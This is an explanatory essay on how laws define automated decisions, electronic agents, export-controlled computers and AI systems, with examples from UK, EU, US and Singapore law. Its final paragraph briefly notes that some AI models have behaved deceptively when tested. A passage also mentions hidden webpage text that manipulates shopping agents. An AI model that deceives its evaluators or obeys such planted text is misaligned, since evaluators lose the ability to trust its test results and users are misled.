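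Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

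For the intelligence services, the same Act sets a much easier test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would apparently fall outside this definition if an officer could have intervened but never did. Parliament could therefore distinguish between having a person available and having that person act, and it chose the weaker requirement for the intelligence services, whose decisions are the state's most secretive.

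Parliament made the general definition harder to avoid but weakened the rule that uses it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Since 5 February 2026, companies using ordinary personal data have generally been free to make significant decisions automatically, but they must tell people about those decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tight restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the change removed people's right not to have computers make most significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. Because the rules are now lighter, companies also have less reason to avoid them by employing a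 token reviewer.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI and Shoosmiths on automated decisions in Britain, explains that human review has two functions in this scheme. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and the law may also require it. If a council officer properly considers a housing application before the council decides it, the decision falls outside the special rules. If nobody does, the council must offer the applicant human intervention afterwards. The report says review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent" in both cases.

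People may be unable to provide such a review even when their employers want them to. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded from the available research that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. They often accept the software's mistakes and override its correct decisions. If he is correct, a stricter definition of review will catch employers who only pretend to check, but it won't make sincere checking much more accurate.

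### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A February draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member governments, shows that the proposal would have replaced the right in Article 22 with a list of circumstances in which a decision "may be based solely on automated processing". The list kept the three existing exceptions, but the one for contracts would have applied even if a person could have made the decision. At present, a borrower can argue that a bank did not need to automate a refusal because its staff could have made the decision.

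Governments resisted the new structure. EDRi, a digital rights group, welcomed signs in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council of the EU had dropped this structure. In April, the Council's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) described a compromise that kept the prohibition and moved the point about contracts into a recital, part of the preamble that guides interpretation. A Council draft from May again begins with the right not to be subject to an automated decision.

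Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, while Parliament had received more than 1,000 amendments and had no position yet. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a June committee draft that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions. Parliament should agree its position in February, after which the two institutions can negotiate, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The Council's drafts keep the word "solely" without defining it, so courts would still have to decide how much a reviewer must do.

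### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City tried to cover software that influences a decision without making it. Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates "automated employment decision tools", which are computational processes that produce a score, classification or recommendation and are used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The process must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, a list broad enough to include most hiring software. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

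"Substantially assist" could have covered any score that a recruiter took seriously. But in April 2023 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection issued rules that limited the phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies solely on the tool's output.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by a person.

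Suppose software scores 1,000 people who apply for jobs at a shop. If recruiters interview the 50 highest scorers and reject everyone else, the law applies. If the shop instead ranks applicants by a formula that weights the software's score at 30 per cent, and a recruiter's rating and work history at 35 per cent each, the law does not apply. Yet if the recruiter rates nearly everyone 7 out of 10 and most applicants have similar work histories, the software's score will still account for almost all the differences in ranking. The rule depends on the weight an employer assigns to the score, which is a poor measure of the score's actual influence.

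The employer also decides whether its tool meets the definition, and does not have to tell anyone if it decides the tool does not. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied the consequences after the city began enforcing the law in July 2023. They had 155 student investigators search employers' websites, as a job applicant would, for the documents the law requires. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates.

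Fewer than one in twenty employers had published an audit, but the researchers could not say how many were breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit uses no software, uses software that the rules exclude, or is ignoring the law, a problem the researchers called "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected people from each group at more than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. American employment lawyers often treat a lower ratio as a sign of discrimination. The tools may have selected people from different groups at such similar rates, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law did not cover their tools.

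In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported that the city had made little effort to check. They counted only two complaints about these tools in the law's first two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software has scored them. The city's information line sent three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the wrong place. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Weak enforcement therefore explains some of the missing audits, and nobody knows how many would have appeared under the broader wording the city council enacted.

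### Programs that make contracts

A contract traditionally requires two parties to agree, but by the 1990s companies' computers were ordering goods from each other without anyone reading the orders. A company that regretted a purchase might argue that nobody had agreed to it.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model statute that every American state except New York has enacted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program, or another automated means, "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without review or action by an individual. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. Congress used nearly the same definition in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, but required only that there be no such review or action "at the time of the action or response". An ordering program can therefore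 be an electronic agent today even if a manager set it up last year.

The term "electronic agent" is slightly misleading, because in ordinary law an agent is a person who can make contracts for somebody else. The drafters thought of an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. E-SIGN likewise protects a contract made through an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

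The uniform act's official comment says its drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset instructions. But it adds that, within the act's useful life, developments in artificial intelligence might produce electronic agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". It cites a 1996 article by Tom Allen and Robin Widdison about computers that learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves. The comment suggests that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to recognise these new abilities.

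### An agent buys the wrong filter

Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to buy a replacement water filter for her refrigerator for less than $60. The agent orders one for $48 from an online shop, but the filter does not fit. The agent easily meets the definition because it is a program that placed the order without her reviewing it. The definition applies even though the agent runs on a language model and chose the filter by reading product pages, which no shopping program could have done in 1999.

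She could argue that she authorised only the purchase of a filter that fits. If she had sent a human assistant, the law of agency might have let her reject a purchase the assistant had no authority to make, unless she had led the shop to believe the assistant had that authority. Her argument is weaker under the tool theory. The shop received a normal order with her name and payment details, and a court would probably attribute it to her.

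The uniform act's rule on errors was designed for people who press the wrong key. It lets an individual cancel a transaction if they made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and that agent gave them no chance to correct it. Here, her own agent made the error. Even if a court counted the error as hers, a confirmation page on the shop's website might be enough of a chance to correct it. She would then have to rely on the general law of mistake. Under that law, a person who alone was mistaken can usually get relief only if the other side caused the mistake, or knew or should have known of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

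A shop has no reason to suspect that a $48 filter is the wrong one, but it would have good reason to question an agent's order for 400 of them to a home address. If the product page wrongly listed the buyer's refrigerator as compatible, or contained hidden text that manipulated shopping agents, the shop caused the mistake and she could probably cancel. Ordinarily, she will depend on the shop's returns policy. She might also claim against the company that made the agent, but the uniform act does not cover that relationship, and the company's terms of service probably limit what she can recover.

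Suppose instead that the agent had shown her the filter and she had clicked "buy" without reading the description. On a strict reading, no electronic agent made this purchase, because an individual acted. She is still bound, this time by her own click, so almost nothing has changed even though the definition no longer applies.

Businesses have tried to avoid responsibility for their own programs too. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for wrong information its website's chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares, in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay compensation. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract, but the tribunal attributed the chatbot's output to the business in much the same way. The American judge in the hacking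 case over Perplexity's shopping Assistant took a similar approach, treating the Assistant as its user's tool.

### Whose knowledge counts

Treating a program as a tool establishes who made the contract, but not what that person knew when the program made it. The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide that question of knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update part of its system, which then stopped receiving prices from other exchanges and stopped posting new orders, so very few orders were left. The exchange's software then calculated that some customers no longer had enough collateral for their loans, and sold their bitcoin to buy ether at the best available price.

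The only remaining offers to sell ether came from B2C2, whose program had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of Quoine's terms, which made completed orders irreversible.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The judges held, by four to one, that when a program is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input, a court should examine the programmer's state of mind. They considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were made. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had included the fallback price in case market data failed.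 The court found that he had not expected anyone to accept it by mistake, so Quoine's argument did not defeat B2C2's contractual claim.

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. His test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would at once have seen a fundamental error. An advantage of this test for unsupervised programs is that it does not require anyone to have known anything when the trades were made.

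The majority's approach is hard to apply to an agent based on a language model. The engineers who trained the model never considered a particular shop or price, and the user may have typed only "find me a bargain". Suppose the agent finds a $2,000 laptop listed for $20, generates a note that the price is probably an error, and orders ten. No person knew of the mistake when the agent placed the order. A court that looked only for human knowledge would let the buyer keep the low price, although a buyer who had written the same note personally would lose it. The trial judge in *Quoine* based his reasoning on programs with no mind of their own, and left open how the law should treat more advanced ones.

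The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in July 2024, comes closer to Mance's approach. It defines an automated system by its ability to act without a person having to review or intervene, so a system still meets the definition if someone happens to check an order. The parties can agree on who the system's actions are attributed to. If they don't, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to take them, which in the filter example is the shopper, not the developer.

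Under a further article, the other party may not rely on a system's action if the person responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. The shop could still enforce the sale of one $48 filter, but probably not the sale of 400. A court does not have to find a programmer or examine what he thought. Judges must still decide what people can reasonably expect from an AI agent, and those expectations may change as agents become more reliable. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

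### One click under two laws

A single system can fall under both kinds of law. Suppose a letting company in Germany uses an AI agent that screens applicants for flats and sends a binding offer to the one it ranks highest. If the company later dislikes the terms of an offer, it cannot escape the offer under rules like those of the American acts or the UN model law by proving that no employee read it. Having an employee approve each offer would not help the company either, since it would be bound either way.

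A rejected applicant is in a weaker position. If the agent rejects her without human involvement, and losing the flat affects her significantly enough, Article 22 applies. The company must then fit within an exception, and she has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. But if an employee clicks "reject" on every application the agent ranks low, the company can argue that the decision was not solely automated. She may answer that the ranking played the determining role, as OQ's credit score did, or that the employee's part was only symbolic, as the Uber drivers showed. To do so, she must first find out how the company made the decision, and the company holds nearly all the evidence.

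Contract law can tolerate an imprecise definition of an electronic agent because somebody is responsible whether or not a system meets it. In data protection law, however, a person's rights depend on whether a decision counts as automated, and the company that would owe her those rights controls how its staff review decisions. A drafter could reduce the company's advantage by requiring it to prove that the human review was real, for example with records of how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the software. But a company could still produce such records without real review by telling its reviewers to wait two minutes on each case and overturn one decision in fifty.

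## Supercomputers defined by a performance number

In the 1990s, US export law defined a high performance computer by how many operations it could carry out per second. Computers above a stated limit needed an export licence for certain countries. Exporters could work out before a sale whether they needed one, so the rule left less room for argument than asking whether a reviewer took a meaningful part in a decision. But computers kept getting faster, so officials had to keep raising the limit.

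The US government wanted to stop hostile countries from using American computers to develop weapons. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, explains that a fast computer can simulate a nuclear explosion, but only with data from real tests, which few countries have. A country with that data can carry out fewer tests, or none, which also helps it hide its progress.

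Weather forecasters and bomb designers can use the same model of computer, so licensing officials cannot tell from a machine what its buyer will do with it. Speed was a convenient proxy for the buyer's purpose. Before the 1990s the world had only a few supercomputers, and American firms made nearly all of them, so a speed limit covered the machines that weapons laboratories wanted and few others. The proxy was never exact, since physicists had designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules.

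### How a computer got its rating

Regulators called the rating "composite theoretical performance" and measured it in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). To calculate it, an engineer first worked out how many arithmetic operations each processor could carry out per second in ideal conditions. The engineer then adjusted that rate for word length, the number of bits in each number the processor handled, by multiplying it by 1/3 + (word length / 96). A processor working with 64-bit numbers kept its full rate, and one working with 32-bit numbers kept two-thirds of it. If the computer had several processors, the engineer combined their ratings, usually discounting each one after the first.

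GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives manufacturers' estimates of MTOPS ratings. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office and now the Government Accountability Office, audits the executive branch for Congress.) An Intel Pentium III Xeon chip running at 550 megahertz rated 1,283 MTOPS, and a 750-megahertz version rated 1,750. Both ratings are two and a third times the clock speed in megahertz. Each additional 550-megahertz chip added 1,100 MTOPS, so a computer with eight rated 8,983.

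These figures were easy to calculate and hard to dispute because nobody had to run a program to get them. But they covered only the processors' theoretical performance. In practice, processors often wait for data, and MTOPS did not account for the speed of the memory or of the connections inside the machine. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that officials, manufacturers and academics compared ratings with real performance in 1997 and found differences of up to a factor of two. Two equally capable computers could therefore face different export rules.

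### From 195 to 190,000

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan. Tier 2 covered much of Latin America, Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe. For the 50 countries in tier 3, including China, Russia, India and Israel, the threshold depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military. The government allowed almost no exports to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya.

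| Announced | Threshold in MTOPS | Exports it governed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | Tier 2 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Tier 3, military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | Tier 3, military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
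| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |

The 2002 threshold was about 974 times the 1992 one, or nearly ten doublings in ten years. However, the 2002 threshold applied only to tier 3, whereas the 1992 one applied generally. Between 1996 and 2002, the tier 3 threshold doubled about every 15 months for civilian buyers and about every 11 months for military buyers.

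By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. The slowest of these rated about 30 times the 1992 threshold, and selling the faster ones to any buyer in China would have required a licence under the 1996 rules. Engineers had designed the F-22, then America's most advanced fighter aircraft, on a Cray supercomputer that rated only 958 MTOPS.

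### Congress fixes the number

The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a buyer in tier 3 was civilian or military, and some got it wrong or broke the law. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that unlicensed machines reached China and Russia, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to violating export law and was fined $8.5 million.

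In November 1997 Congress wrote a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS into section 1211 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998. Before sending a faster computer to a civilian buyer in tier 3, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to check each of these machines after delivery.

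The President could raise the notification threshold, but first had to send Congress a report on how easily other countries could get such computers, all the computers' potential military uses, and what those uses would mean for national security. The new threshold took effect six months after the report.

The licence threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 could rise without the wait, so it rose sooner than the notification threshold. In July 1999 President Clinton raised the licence threshold to 12,300 MTOPS at once, but the notification threshold stayed at 2,000 until early 2000. By October 1999, single chips from AMD and Motorola were rated above 2,000. An exporter could send a civilian buyer in China a computer with one of these chips without a licence, but had to notify the Commerce Department first and give the four departments time to object. In August 2000 the licence threshold rose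 immediately to 28,000, while the notification threshold stayed at 12,500 until the following February.

If performance doubles every year, it rises by about 40 per cent in six months, so officials had good reason to base thresholds on forecasts. In August 2000 they chose a threshold of 28,000 because manufacturers expected a machine rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year.

Few notifications led to a licence requirement. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 high performance computers for tier 3 countries, only 141 of which had needed a licence. In January 2002 a Commerce official, Michael Garcia, testified that about 700 post-delivery checks were outstanding, some of them for computers no longer advanced enough to need a licence. China added to the backlog by controlling when American inspectors could visit. By then Congress had shortened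 the notice period to 60 days, and the increase announced on 2 January 2002 took effect on 5 March.

### Buyers join machines together

The law rated one computer at a time, so buyers could get around it by connecting several that were each slow enough to export without a licence. In such a cluster, software divides a calculation among ordinary computers, which work on the parts at the same time. In May 1999 a Commerce Department advisory committee reported that people had built clusters rated up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. More than a year later, the licence threshold for tier 3 was still only 28,000 MTOPS.

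GAO included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. It also quoted analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, who wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

Clusters were an imperfect substitute for supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data themselves. In 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not match the capabilities of a single high-performance computer. The threshold therefore still made work harder for a foreign weapons laboratory, though it could not keep the laboratory from reaching 70,000 MTOPS.

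Buyers could also order a computer with one processor and three empty slots, then fill the slots with chips that needed no licence. But in 1998, government agencies had no evidence that any country of concern had upgraded American machines in violation of the rules.

Experts suggested other ways to set the threshold. One was to count processors, which would have avoided the need for a new threshold each time chips improved, but engineers did not agree on what counted as one processor. Another was to control any computer fast enough for a published list of the world's 500 most powerful, so that the threshold would rise automatically. Neither would have dealt with clusters.

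### Whether the increases were justified

A 1995 Stanford University study, *Building on the Basics*, provided most of the reasoning for raising the thresholds. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart wrote it for the Commerce and Defense Departments. They argued that a computer becomes impossible to control once it is small, cheap, easy to upgrade and sold in large numbers through resellers. Customers replace their machines after about two years, and the manufacturer may no longer know where the old ones are.

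The study concluded that buyers anywhere could already get computers rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and that by 1997 export controls would no longer be able to restrict those rated at 7,000. Many American military programs ran on computers rated at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above. A threshold of 7,000 could therefore still limit access to some militarily useful computers, while a lower one would burden manufacturers and discredit export controls.

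GAO objected that the study had no empirical evidence for calling some computers "uncontrollable". The study did not estimate what control would cost, and its estimate of when machines might become hard to track ranged from 200 to several thousand sales. The departments had also asked for an assessment of how countries of concern could use fast computers for military purposes, but the study did not include one because the government had not collected the necessary information. Officials raised the thresholds anyway, without a threat assessment of their own. They could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when the study classed anything below 4,000 as uncontrollable.

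GAO and the government also meant different things by availability. GAO asked whether a tier 3 country could buy a fast computer from a foreign manufacturer, and found that it usually could not, because American companies dominated the market and their main rivals were in countries with similar controls. The government asked whether a buyer could get one by any means, including through a reseller or by assembling American parts. The government's question is better for judging whether a threshold works, but GAO's finding weakens the claim that foreign rivals would take any sales American companies lost.

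Slower machines still had military value. In June 1998 the Energy Department found that computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS could help India and Pakistan, which had just gathered data from nuclear tests. It thought fast computers might help China most, especially if a treaty banned testing. A country starting a nuclear programme would need no computers more powerful than PCs for a simple bomb. The harm a sale could do therefore depended heavily on what data the buyer already had, which MTOPS did not measure.

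Later increases had the same weakness. The President's 1999 report discussed the importance of a strong computer industry but not the security effects of foreign military use. The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military applications, although a study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 that ran on computers within the new threshold.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS was the hardest to defend. The government predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002 and named ten companies as suppliers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a machine by May. Officials had relied on what the industry told them. The Defense Department's own figures showed that computers rated at 190,000 MTOPS or less could meet 98 per cent of its military computing needs.

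Commerce replied that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly. The State Department admitted shortcomings in the report but said that clusters had made effective control impossible. GAO had also described the controls as ineffective because of clusters in 2000. But the clusters GAO knew of then reached 70,000 MTOPS, so they were a poor argument for letting countries buy a single, more reliable machine rated at 190,000.

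Defense officials told GAO that the government had chosen 190,000 based on the market and on what it believed it could control. The threshold, originally a proxy for danger, had become an estimate of what would soon be on sale. This supports the critics who thought the government had traded security for sales. But GAO mostly showed that nobody had checked whether a lower threshold would have kept anything important from China or Russia, which does not prove that it would have.

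The cost to American companies is also uncertain. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications for computers rated at 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved all but one. Manufacturers could argue that the wait for a licence deterred other customers.

By this time many officials wanted to abandon MTOPS, but the 1997 statute depended on it. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but he kept them because the law required them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the provisions. That December the Bureau of Industry and Security (2003), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, dropped the licence requirement for exporting computers rated up to 190,000 MTOPS, except to embargoed and sanctioned countries. This followed a change agreed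 in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls.

### A new unit in 2006

In December 2005 the Wassenaar countries adopted a replacement for MTOPS called adjusted peak performance. It counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, which physicists use for precise simulations. The unit is the weighted teraflop, a teraflop being a trillion such operations per second. The weighting multiplies a processor's peak rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it is not. The formula therefore gave the specialised processors in traditional supercomputers a higher rating than ordinary server chips with the same peak rate.

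President Bush adopted the new formula in February 2006, with a threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that his report to Congress again did not fully cover the three required subjects. The new unit better reflected a computer's capacity for the work that worried officials, but it still measured theoretical peak performance. Officials later had to raise this threshold many times over too.

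### Chips designed to fall below the line

Adjusted peak performance was a poor measure of computing power for artificial intelligence. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so AI chips do most of their calculations with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which the measure does not count. The US government needed another metric when it decided in October 2022 to restrict China's access to these chips.

Under the 2022 rule, a chip's score was the number of operations it could perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it used. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The rule covered a chip that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia lowered the chip's connection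 speed to 400 gigabytes per second, kept its processing power the same, and sold the result in China as the A800.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the condition about connection speed. A data centre chip was controlled if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called "total processing performance", or TPP. The rule also covered some weaker chips with a high "performance density", meaning TPP divided by chip area. This was meant to stop companies from evading the controls by buying more small chips and combining them, the kind of evasion that had undermined MTOPS.

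Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under one of the new limits, 2,400. It had fast memory, which the rule did not measure but which matters a great deal when a large language model answers questions. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too.

The Bureau has since added memory bandwidth to its criteria, but it did so to relax the controls. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule, ended the presumption that the Bureau would refuse licences to export certain chips from the United States to China. The Bureau would instead judge applications individually for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the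 score at which chips start to need a licence.

Exporters must meet other conditions, whatever the chip's score. They may send China no more than half as many units of a product as they ship to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance. Without independent testing, officials enforcing any performance threshold have to depend on the manufacturer's figures.

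### Counting the data centre

A Chinese company can rent chips over the internet from a data centre in another country instead of importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote computing to get around limits on shipping chips.

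Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's parent is headquartered there. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, the threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that already provided this much had 90 days to get a licence. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

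The new rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where officials see a high risk that someone will divert them. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule formally repeals the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have set up worldwide licensing and controlled the weights of some AI models, but which the government never enforced.

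The MTOPS rules did not account for what buyers did with several machines, but the 2026 rule adds up the performance of all the chips in a data centre, and across separate data centres if they are linked to share work. A chipmaker cannot escape this threshold by making each chip slightly weaker, though data centre operators have more options. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether regulators would count the sites together, and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. As chips get faster, fewer of them will be needed to reach the threshold of 12 million. Many AI statutes have a related problem because they count the computing power used to train a model.

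## How AI statutes define AI systems and frontier models

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft defined an "AI system" as software developed with one or more of the "techniques and approaches" in an annex. The annex listed machine learning, including deep learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, including search and optimisation methods. The software also had to generate outputs, such as content, predictions or decisions, for "human-defined objectives".

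Unlike the American definition of an autodialer, the EU's list risked covering too much. Nearly any program that analyses data uses statistics, and a route planner uses search, so the annex could have classified much ordinary software as AI. It would also have covered ChatGPT, but the draft had no suitable rules for a chatbot. Most of the draft's duties depended on the provider's intended use for a system, such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers. A language model can do both, along with many unrelated tasks, and the company that trained it may never learn what its customers use it for. Governments and the European Parliament spent much of the next two years adding a separate category for general-purpose models.

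### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The Act as adopted in 2024 defines an AI system, without listing techniques, as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The system's objectives may be "explicit or implicit", because training can give a neural network an objective that nobody wrote down. The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" but need not, so a network whose weights stay fixed still qualifies.

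Since autonomy can vary widely, the definition relies mainly on the word "infers" to separate AI from other software. The Act's preamble says the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules people have written. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude a database that picks out recent customers, a chess program that judges positions by programmed rules of thumb, and a forecast that simply repeats a past average.

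The guidelines also exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, long-established ways of fitting a formula to data, although they acknowledge that such models can infer. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act, which treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Many credit scores come from logistic regression, so a lender could argue that its score is not AI, even if the score is an automated decision under data protection law, as SCHUFA's was. A borrower could answer that the guidelines count supervised learning as AI, and that fitting a regression to the records of past borrowers is supervised learning. Legislators had deleted the list of techniques, but officials relied on techniques again to explain "infers".

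American legislatures have mostly copied their definitions of AI from each other. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) traces nearly every current legal definition to one of four originals. The oldest, in a 2018 defence act, is an open definition that "includes" five descriptions, one of them a system "designed to think or act like a human". A federal act of 2020 describes a system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for human-defined objectives. Unlike the EU's draft of a few months later, it does not mention content. A developer might argue that a chatbot writing a poem makes none of these, though the argument is weak because a language model works by predicting the next piece of text. California's more recent frontier law avoids the problem with wording close to the EU's.

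### A number for generality

Under the EU Act, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". A company can't tell from either phrase whether its model qualifies. In July 2025 the Commission issued a second set of guidelines, in which it suggests treating a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

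A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. MTOPS measured a machine's speed, whereas AI laws count the total calculations used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from LawAI, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled.

Engineers estimate the total as six times the number of parameters (mostly weights) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^23 operations. The Commission chose that number because it is typical for a model of this size trained on a large amount of data.

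The threshold is only a guide. The guidelines exclude a model above it that only transcribes speech, sharpens images or generates music, and they include a model below it that is exceptionally versatile. Adams and colleagues point out that the Commission did not explain "competently". The word also implies that only competent models need regulating, although, as they observe, people are often regulated because they are incompetent.

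### What a frontier definition can measure

Legislators who worry about catastrophic harm want a much smaller category than "general-purpose", and this category is usually called "frontier models". Bullock, Van Arsdale, Arnold and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, examine the measures such a definition can use.

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is the most common measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts from the planned size of the model and its data, and an outsider with access to the records can check it afterwards. But compute is an input, and it indicates danger only indirectly. More compute tends to make a model more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous. The measure is also inexact because there is no agreed standard for what to count, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds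 for AI Governance* points out. Most published estimates include only the final run of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of general data. The preamble to the EU Act also counts fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, and the compute used to generate artificial training data.

A capability test classifies a model by what it can do, so better training methods do not make the test obsolete. However, nobody can apply it until the model exists, so it cannot determine whether a company must take precautions during training. Capabilities are usually measured with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, but it is hard to write one that represents everything a general model can do. A developer may also test too little, and some models have behaved deceptively when tested.

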